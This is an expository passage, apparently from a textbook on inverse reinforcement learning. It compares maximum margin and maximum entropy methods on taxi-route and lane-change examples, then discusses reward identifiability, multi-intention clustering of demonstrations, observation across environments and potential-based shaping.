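One test of MMPBoost used a greyscale aerial image, with only the brightness of each cell, five blurred copies of the image and a constant as the original features. Linear maximum margin planning gave almost every cell the same high cost, so its paths were nearly straight lines. This is the route-planning counterpart of the lane-change car's zero reward, since a uniform cost does not distinguish one kind of terrain from another. The first feature that MMPBoost added was largely a road detector, and the resulting paths matched human ones well.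 In another test, with 301 examples from a person driving a robot by remote control, MMPBoost outperformed a cost system that engineers had tuned for weeks after only a few rounds of its own training.

MMPBoost cannot separate the left car from the right car with the original two features. Both cars have the values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so the classifier would receive identical inputs with opposite labels. MMPBoost can combine measurements in new ways, as it did to find roads, but it cannot add missing ones. If the original features included lane position, the classifier could separate the two cars in the first round. Irrelevant features cause a different problem. Levine and colleagues partly attribute MMPBoost's weak results on their simulated highway to its classifiers using only two paths at a time, which prevents them from accounting for how a new feature affects the rest of the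 road.

Richer rewards also improved predictions on real roads, but the disadvantage that Ziebart and colleagues described remained. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared how often different methods predicted a driver's exact route in nine metropolitan areas. With a linear reward, maximum margin planning was right 42.4% of the time, slightly below a hand-tuned baseline's 42.7%, while the maximum entropy method reached 45.2%. With a separate reward parameter for every road segment, maximum margin planning rose to 48.5% and maximum entropy to 49.2%. Adding a neural network to those parameters widened the gap again, as maximum margin planning fell to 46.8% and maximum entropy rose to 50.1%.

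## Pittsburgh taxi drivers and the maximum entropy choice

Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum entropy method in 2008 to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many behaviours can match the expert's features, and unlike maximum margin planning, the method uses a fixed rule to choose among them. It also predicted drivers' routes better than maximum margin planning in the Google Maps comparison.

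### The least committed match

Feature matching alone allows absurd predictions. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

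The principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, excludes such solutions. The *entropy* of a distribution P over routes ζ measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ).

Entropy is zero when one route is certain and largest when all routes are equally probable. The method picks the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that match the expert's features. For the imaginary driver, this spreads the interstate miles and bridge crossings over many trips.

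Exercise 18.5 in *Imitation Learning* applies the maximum entropy principle to an elevator in a high-rise. Three policies are equally good at matching an expert's features, such as how long customers wait, but they divide the elevator's time differently among ten floors. The solution is policy B, which divides the time most evenly. With natural logarithms, an exactly even division has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, while spending half the time on one floor and dividing the rest evenly among the others gives 1.79.

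The textbook calls these floor times "analogous to" distributions over trajectories, but the two can differ. An elevator that visits the ten floors in a fixed cycle spends equal time on each, but its trajectory is completely predictable, so it has zero entropy. Ziebart and colleagues maximise the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories.

### How reward weights come out of the entropy

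Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of route ζ, and let f̃ be their average over the recordings. The method maximises H(P) under two constraints: the expected totals must equal f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The solution takes three steps:

1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, which gives H(P) + w·(Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) − f̃) + ν(Σ P(ζ) − 1).
2. Set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero: −log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + ν = 0.
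3. Solve for the probability: P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all routes.

The multipliers in the vector w, which enforce the match, work like reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e (about 2.72) times as probable. Entropy is strictly concave, so only one distribution can maximize it.

To find w, the method maximises the average log-probability of the recorded routes:

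ℓ(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(ζ)f(ζ), the feature totals that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

∇ℓ(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ),

which is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones. Because ℓ is concave, a climb along this gradient cannot get stuck on a lower peak, and if it reaches a maximum, the features match.

The fit returns a single w, so an observer who wants the whole range of rewards that could explain a driver still needs another method. Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, but the distribution in the derivation is over trajectories.

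A real road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each road segment. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass converts these probabilities into the expected number of visits to each segment.

### When actions have random outcomes

The derivation assumes that the driver's actions completely determine the route. If outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply exp(w·f(ζ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the route and rescale. They present this as an approximation that is reasonable when randomness has little effect on behaviour.

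The approximation can fail badly when randomness matters. Suppose a driver can wait behind a lorry, with reward 0, or squeeze through a gap. Squeezing through succeeds half the time, with reward 2, and otherwise causes a crash, with reward −100. The approximation gives waiting a weight of 1, success a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and a crash a weight of practically zero. It therefore predicts a successful squeeze with probability 0.79, although no driver can succeed more than half the time and the expected reward of trying is −49.

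Gleave and Toyer trace this risk-seeking to the entropy itself. The entropy of a trajectory has two parts, one from the driver's choices and one from the random outcomes, so maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The remedy is to maximise only the first part, called *causal entropy*. With V as the value of a state and Q as the value of an action, the resulting policy satisfies

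Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],
V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions,
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The calculation now averages over next states before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome cannot cancel out a disastrous one. In the example, Q is −49 for squeezing through the gap and 0 for waiting, so the probability of squeezing through is about 5 × 10⁻²².

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues began the correction in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, which calls their earlier treatment approximate and moves the average inside the exponent. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey then developed the general principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. By 2022, Gleave and Toyer considered methods based on this principle the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

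*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defends the original formula in another way, by proving that it gives the distribution closest to the environment's own transition probabilities among those that match the features. This proof justifies the formula rigorously but doesn't change it, so the formula still predicts that the driver will squeeze through the gap.

The paper also shows that the algorithm published in 2008 does not always compute the gradient exactly. With 50 demonstrations on a small grid of slippery ice, the reward learned by an exact algorithm led to a loss in value of 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm.

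### Predicting taxi routes

The problems with random outcomes do not arise in the taxi study, because a driver who turns left at a junction reaches the street on the left. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS recordings from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. The road network has over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them.

They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy. They used 20% of the rest for training and 80%, or 7,403 trips, for testing. The model has 22 features. Most of them count miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and the others count transitions: straight on, left, right, hard left and hard right. One set of weights covers all drivers and destinations. To save time and limit loops, they compared each route during training only with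 a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives.

Each method then predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end. For each method, the table shows the average share of the distance it predicted correctly, the share of trips for which it predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly, and the average log-probability it assigned to the actual route.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log-probability |
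|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest-cost route under the action-based model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level. It matches 3.5 percentage points more of the distance than maximum margin planning does. The fastest route already matches 72.38% of the distance, so most of the accuracy does not depend on learning a reward.

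The action-based model chooses each turn with a probability that depends on the best route available after it, so it can give routes with equal reward different probabilities. Suppose three routes have the same reward, and two of them share their first turn. The action-based model gives those two routes 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives each route one third.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later tested the 2008 algorithm on taxi routes in Porto. The algorithm predicted routes much less accurately than choosing the shortest route did, and the exact algorithm did better than both. The Pittsburgh training was limited to reasonable routes, which may have hidden this weakness. The Porto result counts against the published algorithm more than against the maximum entropy principle.

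### From good predictions to a driver's reasons

The taxi model treats left and right turns as separate features and learns a cost for each. A model that replaced the drivers' left turns with right turns would not match the recordings, so the textbook's left-right tie does not arise. But the learned cost of a left turn does not explain why drivers avoid or accept such turns. They may dislike waiting for oncoming traffic, worry about accidents or have passengers who complain, and any of these reasons could produce the same turn counts.

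Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the study can test only the predictions. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports better predictions, with 82.6% of the distance matched. Its model was trained on 80% of the trips and also used the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment. Better predictions don't show whether the learned weights reflect the drivers' reasons. Ziebart and colleagues say that the model does not "explicitly understand that one route is more stressful than another", but learns to imitate the avoidance of stressful routes.

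The same model can estimate a driver's destination from the part of the route driven so far. Its average error falls from 6.70 km after 10% of a trip to 3.32 km after 90%. A destination is also a kind of intent, but it can be checked against the end of the recorded trip, unlike the penalty a driver attaches to a left turn.

Even perfect predictions would leave some of the weights undetermined, because the features overlap. One example in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* lists 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 of major streets and 0.3 of local streets, which total 5.6 miles. The miles in the four speed categories also total 5.6, as do those in the three lane categories. Adding 10 seconds per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting the same amount from the cost of every speed category therefore leaves the cost of every route unchanged. The data can show that a mile of highway costs less than a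 mile of local street at the same speed and with the same number of lanes, but not how much of the cost common to all miles belongs to road type and how much to speed.

Adding a separate feature for every road segment makes the features overlap more. The model can then assign the cost of a highway mile to highways in general or to the particular segments the driver used. Ziebart and colleagues subtract a penalty on squared weights to prevent overfitting, and this penalty also determines how the model divides costs between overlapping features.

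The turn costs in the 2008 study, which also includes a learned fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, are similarly ambiguous. If every transition belongs to one of the five types, subtracting one second from this fixed cost and adding one second to the cost of each transition type changes the total cost of all routes between two points by the same amount. The difference between the costs of left and right turns stays the same, but the absolute cost of a left turn is not identifiable.

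*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that the method leads to a unique reward. This is true only if no nonzero weighting of the features gives the same total on every route. If one does, adding any multiple of those weights to w leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### The left car becomes an even split

The lane-change car's two features do not overlap in this way. With w = 0, the model gives each of the 17 routes probability 1/17 and predicts totals of (1.59, 1.22). The left car's totals are (1, 0), so the first gradient is (−0.59, −1.22) and both weights become negative.

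The left car and the right car have the same features, so they have the same probability under any weights, and the left car's probability can never exceed one half. The table shows how it approaches that limit as the driver's true weights, (−0.2, −1), are scaled up.

| Weights | Left car's route | Right car's route | The other 15 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 88.2% |
| (−0.2, −1) | 17.7% | 17.7% | 64.5% |
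| (−0.4, −2) | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| (−1, −5) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| (−2, −10) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.01% |

No finite weights match (1, 0) exactly. This point is a corner of the set of achievable feature vectors, so matching it requires the other 15 routes to have probability zero, but the model's exponential form gives every route a positive probability. The fitted weights therefore grow without limit, and the predicted probabilities of left and right each approach one half, although the expert always went left.

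The maximum entropy answer is unique, whereas the maximum margin algorithm could return either car. But an observer still does not learn why the driver went left.

The lane-change weight is no more reliable than before. If gradient ascent takes small steps, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches (−0.21, −1), the direction in which the left car outscores every route with different features by the widest margin. This direction is close to the driver's true weights only by luck. A driver with weights (0.5, −1), who enjoys changing lanes, would produce the same recording and the same fit.

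The sign is negative because random driving averages 1.59 discounted lane changes, while the left car makes one. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the sign depended on an arbitrary starting policy. Here the comparison is always with random driving, so the result is repeatable, but it is no better as evidence of what the driver likes.

A penalty keeps the weights finite. Subtracting 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) from the average log-probability gives weights of about (−1.38, −3.37) and a probability of 47% for each car. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 changes the weights to about (−0.85, −1.80) and each car's probability to 34%, so the ratio between the weights also depends on the penalty.

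A less consistent driver would reveal more about the weights. If someone chose routes with the model's probabilities for (−0.2, −1), the average totals over many drives would be about (1.50, 0.75). These totals are not at a corner, and the fit would return exactly (−0.2, −1). The driver's mistakes show how much worse each alternative is, whereas a driver who always takes a best route shows only that the alternatives are no better. The fit also determines the scale of the weights, since doubling them raises the two cars' combined probability from 35% to 66%. Theorems about when such drivers' rewards are identifiable build on this. However, left and right would still have equal probability.

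### Is the even split neutral?

Ziebart and colleagues argue that any matching distribution other than the maximum entropy one would show a preference that the features do not imply. An observer who knows only that μ = (1, 0) has no reason to predict left over right. Gleave and Toyer add a game-theoretic argument that the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss when an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The thesis *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* gives the same justification for the causal version.

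Suppose the observer assigns probability q to the lane-change car going left. The loss is −log q if the car goes left and −log(1 − q) if it goes right. At q = 0.9, the worst-case loss is 2.30. At q = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whichever way the car goes, and no other q has a lower worst-case loss.

The method also keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. In an early abstract, Ziebart and colleagues point out that the learner earns nearly as much reward as the expert even when the exact reward function is "unrecoverable (without ambiguity)" from the data. If the driver also has the exit on the left, which the two features do not capture, a learner that splits evenly loses 0.678 on average, half as much as one that always goes right.

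The log-loss argument is weaker for an observer who still has the recordings. Ten recordings of the left car have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the even split, so the data support a preference for left. The fit ignores that evidence because the left and right cars have the same features. The adversary can choose a car that always goes right only because the observer has discarded the recordings that rule it out.

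Separate features for left and right moves would preserve the evidence of which way the driver went. If the driver went left every time, the predicted probability of going left would approach one, but the weight on moving right would fall without limit relative to the weight on moving left. The learned reward would then imply a strong aversion to moving right, even if the driver had only happened to go left.

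The even split also depends on how the observer counts routes. Suppose the motorway has a second outer lane on the left, with the same features as the first, and the car can enter it directly from the middle. Three routes now have μ = (1, 0), and the predicted probability of going left tends to two thirds, although the expert's feature totals have not changed.

Arora and Doshi say that the margin biases the learned reward and that maximum entropy avoids any bias. But they also describe a variant that maximises entropy over deterministic policies instead of trajectories. For the original lane-change car with w = 0, this variant gives the left car a probability of 8.3% (144 in 1,728) instead of 5.9%. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats ordinary entropy as the special case in which randomness counts equally in every state, and its method learns other weightings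 from the demonstrations.

Each version is least committed under its own way of counting. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes both the maximum margin and the maximum entropy methods as using specific criteria to select one reward from the feasible set. The entropy criterion has clear advantages for prediction because it handles imperfect drivers and gives every route a probability. But the reward it selects is no better evidence of what the driver wants than any other reward in the set.

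## Demonstrations pooled from several drivers

Counting left and right lane changes separately shows which way a single driver went. If the demonstrations come from several drivers, feature matching uses the average of their counts, which does not show whether each driver prefers one side.

### Two camps or one indifferent driver

Suppose the features are "moves left", "moves right" and "in the middle lane". Half the drivers on the three-lane road always pass the lorry on the left, with μ = (1, 0, 0), and half always pass it on the right, with μ = (0, 1, 0). The average over all drivers is (0.5, 0.5, 0). In another population, every driver tosses a fair coin before each drive to choose a side, and the average is again (0.5, 0.5, 0). The average shows that half the drives go left, but not whether the same people go left each time.

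A single reward can explain this average only if moving left and moving right have equal weights, since otherwise one route would have a higher reward. The observer would conclude that everyone is indifferent. This may be right for the coin-tossers, but it is wrong for the two camps if the left-goers' weights are (−0.2, −1.2, −1) and the right-goers' are (−1.2, −0.2, −1). A learner that matches the average then takes each passenger the wrong way half the time and loses 1 each time, or 0.5 on average. No other single policy has a lower average loss over the two camps, though a learner that knew each passenger's camp would lose nothing.

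Keeping the drivers' records separate helps only if some drivers appear more than once. If each driver drives only once, every record in both populations is either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). The table shows what a second drive adds for these two populations and for a third, whose drivers go their preferred way 80% of the time.

| Population | Each driver's chance of going left | Average μ | Two different drivers choose different sides | One driver changes sides between two drives |
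|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 1 or 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 50% | 0% |
| Two leaning camps | 0.8 or 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 50% | 32% |
| Coin-tossers | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 50% | 50% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general rule for people who choose between two options. Left scores +1, right scores −1, and m is a driver's average score over many drives. Two drives differ with probability (1 − E[m²])/2 if they are by the same driver and (1 − E[m]²)/2 if they are by different drivers. The gap is half the variance of m across drivers. For the leaning camps, m is 0.6 or −0.6, so the variance is 0.36 and the gap is 18 percentage points, as in the table.

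We cannot tell from repeated drives whether a driver has no preference or a preference that changes from day to day, because both kinds of driver go left half the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain would reveal how often they have no preference, but a driver behind a lorry can abstain only by staying behind it.

### Teachers who want nearly the same thing

Pooling works best when the drivers share a goal and differ only by small errors. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) model this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. Teacher i has the weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where w* is a common set of weights and ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher. Each teacher follows an optimal policy under wᵢ. The learner sees one trajectory from each teacher and aims to do well under w*.

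Their analysis compares the learner with a *uniform mixture*, which picks one teacher's policy at random for each drive. A learner that matches the teachers' average features to within ε/3 has a value within ε of the uniform mixture's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the trajectories are long enough and the number of teachers n satisfies

n ≥ 72k ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

With k = 3 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means about 8 million teachers and at least 60 steps from each. The theorem holds for any collection of teachers, however much they disagree, but it only shows that the learner will be about as good as a teacher picked at random.

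Whether that is good enough depends on the noise. Let π* be the best policy under w*, and πᵢ the teacher's policy. A bound on the teacher's loss follows in four steps:

1. The teacher's policy is optimal under wᵢ, so wᵢ·μ(πᵢ) ≥ wᵢ·μ(π*).
2. Putting in wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ and rearranging gives w*·μ(π*) − w*·μ(πᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ·(μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*)).
3. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, the difference between the two μ vectors has length at most 2√k/(1 − γ).
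4. If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the length of ηᵢ is at most σ√k on average. The average loss is therefore at most 2kσ/(1 − γ).

The policy is therefore near-optimal when σ is small. Adding more teachers does not make it optimal, because the average always includes people who drive suboptimally under w*.

In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the uniform mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this using a problem with one state and three actions, in which each action is best for exactly a third of the noisy teachers. They choose the features so that three different versions of w*, each favouring a different action, all produce this same split. Even an observer who knew the policies of infinitely many teachers could not tell which version was true. Any algorithm must give at least one action a probability of one third or less, and if that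 action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than a random teacher.

The experiments used two tasks on 10 by 10 grids, with 50 teachers who each supplied 30 steps. In the sailing task, a boat collects rewards that depend on ten random features of each square. In the milk task, a walker fetches milk while soothing crying babies and avoiding quiet ones. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm earned almost exactly as much reward as the uniform mixture in both tasks. As σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the mixture's reward fell from 14.27 to 9.84 in the sailing task and from 3.93 to 0.39 in the milk task. At very high noise, the sailing learner did about as well as one that moved at random.

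An observer can sometimes choose better than the average teacher by using the whole distribution of choices. In a further test with one state, three actions and 500 teachers, Noothigattu and colleagues looked for the weights that, with Gaussian noise added, best reproduced how often teachers chose each action. For a wide range of settings, this identified the best action every time, even where most teachers preferred other actions. The method relies on knowing what kind of noise separates the teachers' weights from w*.

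Drivers in two opposed camps do not fit this model. Their average weights are (−0.7, −0.7, −1), so the "noise" is (0.5, −0.5, 0) for a left-goer and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for a right-goer. This breaks the formal assumption that the noise on one weight is independent of the noise on the others. More seriously, w* is no longer anyone's goal. Left and right tie under the average weights, so a learner that goes each way half the time is optimal, but the actual drivers still lose 0.5 per drive. Noothigattu and colleagues assume like-minded teachers partly because pooling people with "wildly divergent" rewards may not produce coherent behaviour.

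### Sorting drives by inferred reward

If the drivers have different goals, the observer can try to group their trajectories before inferring any rewards from them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do the grouping and the inference together, using a standard statistical method called expectation–maximisation:

1. Choose a number of clusters, K, and give each one random reward weights and a share of the population.
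2. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it came from each cluster, given the cluster's share and how probable its reward makes the recorded actions.
3. Update the shares and refit each cluster's reward, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging there.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

A small test used a grid with puddles and 12 trajectories, five from someone who avoided puddles and seven from someone who ignored them. The method started with five clusters and ended with two distinct policies and three copies. After the first round, it assigned one ambiguous trajectory from the person who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the person who avoided them.

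The main test used a simulated three-lane highway. A person imitated four drivers: "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. The features were speed, collisions and off-road visits, plus the negative of each. The demonstrations lasted between ten seconds and two minutes, and the method ran for ten rounds with K = 6.

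The learner then had to serve a new driver, who was in fact the Student. It used the new drive to calculate the probability of each cluster, averaged the clusters' rewards using those probabilities, and planned for the result. This earned more under the Student's reward than learning from the new drive alone or from all the drives pooled. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues conclude that mixing data from several experts is undesirable, although their four drivers differed in exactly the things the features measured. None of the features records direction, so on a symmetric road the method would put drivers who go left and drivers who go right in the same cluster.

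With separate features for left and right, the method could form two clusters, but that would not prove that some drivers prefer left and others prefer right. Suppose ten drivers supply one drive each, and five go each way. Two clusters, one for each side, give every recording a probability of 1/2. So does a single cluster of indifferent drivers. The data therefore support both explanations equally, and which one the method returns depends on K, the chosen number of clusters.

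Now suppose each driver supplies two drives and goes the same way both times. If the method treats each pair as one trajectory, a pair has probability 1/2 under two clusters and 1/4 under indifference. With ten drivers, the recordings are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable under two clusters as under indifference.

### Overtaking on the left and on the right

Li, Song and Ermon (2017) tested a similar idea on overtaking. Their method, InfoGAIL, extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. InfoGAIL adds a hidden code, drawn at random at the start of each drive and fixed until the end. The policy's actions can depend on the code, and a second network learns to predict the code from the car's behaviour. Training rewards the policy when these predictions are correct,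 which encourages it to drive differently under different codes.

A person produced the demonstrations by driving in a racing simulator and overtaking another car on either side. The 80 trajectories had 100 frames each and no labels for left or right. The policy used camera images and a few measurements such as speed, and its code had two equally probable values.

After training, one value of the code produced overtaking on the left and the other on the right, with a few exceptions. The guessing network assigned 81.9% of the expert's state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 50% for chance, 55.4% for K-means, a simple clustering method, and 90.8% for a neural network trained with labels.

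Plain GAIL failed. It overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, apparently because it was also reproducing some of the left-hand demonstrations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which evaluates each state-action pair separately, so the policy can match most pairs without matching any complete drive.

InfoGAIL separates ways of overtaking, which may not correspond to different drivers. Li and colleagues note that one person may act differently in the same situation on different occasions. They also set the number of code values to two in advance.

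### How many intentions?

A wrong guess about that number can make the clusters much less accurate. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested Ess-InfoGAIL, a later method of the same kind that also uses a few labelled demonstrations. On a simulated hopping robot with three behaviours, it got a perfect clustering score of 1 with three codes, but only 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve. Their own method, CoMI-IRL, groups trajectories by similarity, without fixing the number of groups, and then learns a reward for each group. It scored 1.00 on the same task.

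CoMI-IRL's result on a robot arm shows why a behaviour should not be equated with an intention. The demonstrations contained six goals, but the method found 12 clusters because the arm reached each goal with its elbow sometimes up and sometimes down. The true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip. The rewards learned from single clusters penalised the other elbow position, and their average distance from the true reward was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each goal reduced the distance to 0.54. An observer could similarly conclude from a cluster of left-hand overtakes that the reward penalises overtaking on the right.

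Demonstrations can also vary because drivers choose inconsistently. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) gives each trajectory a reward and a *temperature*, which measures how randomly the demonstrator chooses among better and worse actions. The paper proves that with K rewards, H temperatures and |S| states, trajectories of at least 2KH|S| − 1 actions are long enough to determine the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination. The proof assumes a known environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and it fixes the scale of the rewards and removes reward shaping. For two rewards and two temperatures on an endless three-lane road with one state per lane, 23 actions are enough.

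The theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact distribution of trajectories. In simulations with only ten actions per trajectory, adding trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to classify individual trajectories. Longer trajectories improved both the reward estimates and the classification.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks. The best-fitting model had four rewards and three temperatures. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the best model with a single temperature was 179 points worse, but a model with three rewards and three temperatures was only 1.75 points worse. The evidence for differences in consistency is therefore much stronger than for a fourth kind of preference.

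The birds' ages offer some outside support for the groups. The storks that headed south-west averaged 0.17 years old, compared with 2.40 years for the group that tended to stay in the north. But older storks may stay because they win the competition for food there. The model assumes that all the birds face the same environment, so a difference in access to food could appear in its results as a difference in preferences.

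## One driver observed in several environments

More recordings of the left car on the same road leave the same rewards feasible. Recordings from a different road can rule some of them out, as long as the driver has the same preferences on both roads. To compare roads, we redefine the second feature as whether the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle, instead of whether it is in the middle lane. On the original road, the car is stuck exactly when it is in the middle lane, so the earlier figures still hold.

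### The same driver without the lorry

If the lorry is gone and all three lanes are clear, a driver with weights (−0.2, −1) stays in the middle lane, because staying has value 0 and moving left has value −0.2. A driver who also gains 0.5 per step in the left lane, because the exit is on that side, still moves left, for a value of −0.2 + 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.155. Both drivers could produce the same recording behind the lorry, but their recordings on the empty road would differ.

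Staying put on the empty road also rules out a positive lane-change weight, w₁, because a driver who enjoyed changing lanes would do it at every step. With the stuck weight at −1, this narrows the feasible range for w₁ from between −2.71 and 0.526 to between −2.71 and 0. A third road, where the lorry turns off after the first step, narrows the range further. Staying put there gives a total reward of −1, so a driver who changes lanes anyway must have a w₁ of at least −1.

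On the empty road, the second feature is zero whatever the car does, so no amount of driving there would show how much the driver dislikes being stuck. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity, because an environment can reveal only the weights that affect how its possible trajectories compare.

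With "in the left lane" as a third feature, a learner could mistake a chance move left for a preference for the left lane. Observing the driver on a second road helps limit this error. If the driver stays put on the empty road and w₁ is −0.2, the left-lane weight can be at most 0.2/2.71, or about 0.074 per step. This rules out a weight of 0.5 but still allows a slight preference for the left.

### A preference the features cannot express

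Suppose the observer keeps the two original features and watches the driver who has the exit on the left. On the empty road, this driver changes lane exactly once. If w₁ were positive, changing lane at every step would be better, and if w₁ were negative, never changing lane would be better, so w₁ must be 0. Combined with the driver's behavior on the original road, this leaves (0, −1) as the only nonzero reward, up to scale.

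The observer has identified a unique reward, but it is wrong because the driver dislikes changing lanes and likes the left lane. On an empty road, a planner using (0, −1) has no reason to prefer any route, and if it happens to stay in the middle lane, the driver loses 1.155.

Observing the driver on another road can reveal the mistake. Suppose traffic in the left lane holds the car up 30% of the time, while the other lanes are clear. Each step in the left lane is still worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the driver on average, so moving left has value −0.2 + 0.2 × 2.71 = 0.342 and the driver goes left. With only the two features, the driver seems to change lanes in order to be stuck more often. No nonzero weights explain the driver's choices on all three roads.

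The observer can infer from the contradiction that something is missing, but not what. The driver might need to reach an exit, prefer the view from the left, or misjudge the traffic. Adding more roads cannot fix the reward either, because every reward in the span assigns equal value to the left and right lanes whenever conditions in them are the same.

### Potential-based shaping

A reward with a separate number for every state and action can express a liking for the left lane. It also has a freedom of its own. *Potential-based shaping* starts from a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number. It then adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole drive, the additions are

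−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

On an endless drive, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the drive starts. This changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For example, take an endless three-lane road with γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere. The added reward is 0.9 for entering the left lane, −0.1 for each further step there and −1 for leaving it. For a car that moves left for good, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For a car that moves left and comes straight back, it is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The added reward therefore has no effect on how the person drives, even though it seems to describe someone who loves entering the left lane and hates leaving it.

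Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. In their result, the added reward depends on the state that actually follows. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the additions cancel only for the transitions and discount factor used to calculate them. For example, if one in ten attempts to move left fails, shaping would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average for an attempt, but the old reward still gives 0.9. If the driver is instead less patient, with γ = 0.5, moving left for good gives a total of 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.8. The added reward now gives the driver a reason to go left that it would not otherwise have.

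### Two policies from the same reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this into a theorem. They assume the maximum causal entropy form, in which the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. A small λ means that the agent nearly always takes the best action. Let f be the unknown reward, T the transition probabilities and v the agent's value function. The reward follows from the policy in three lines:

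1. Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), which is the value of action a in state s.
2. λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s), which is the agent's rule for choosing actions.
3. f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), after combining the two.

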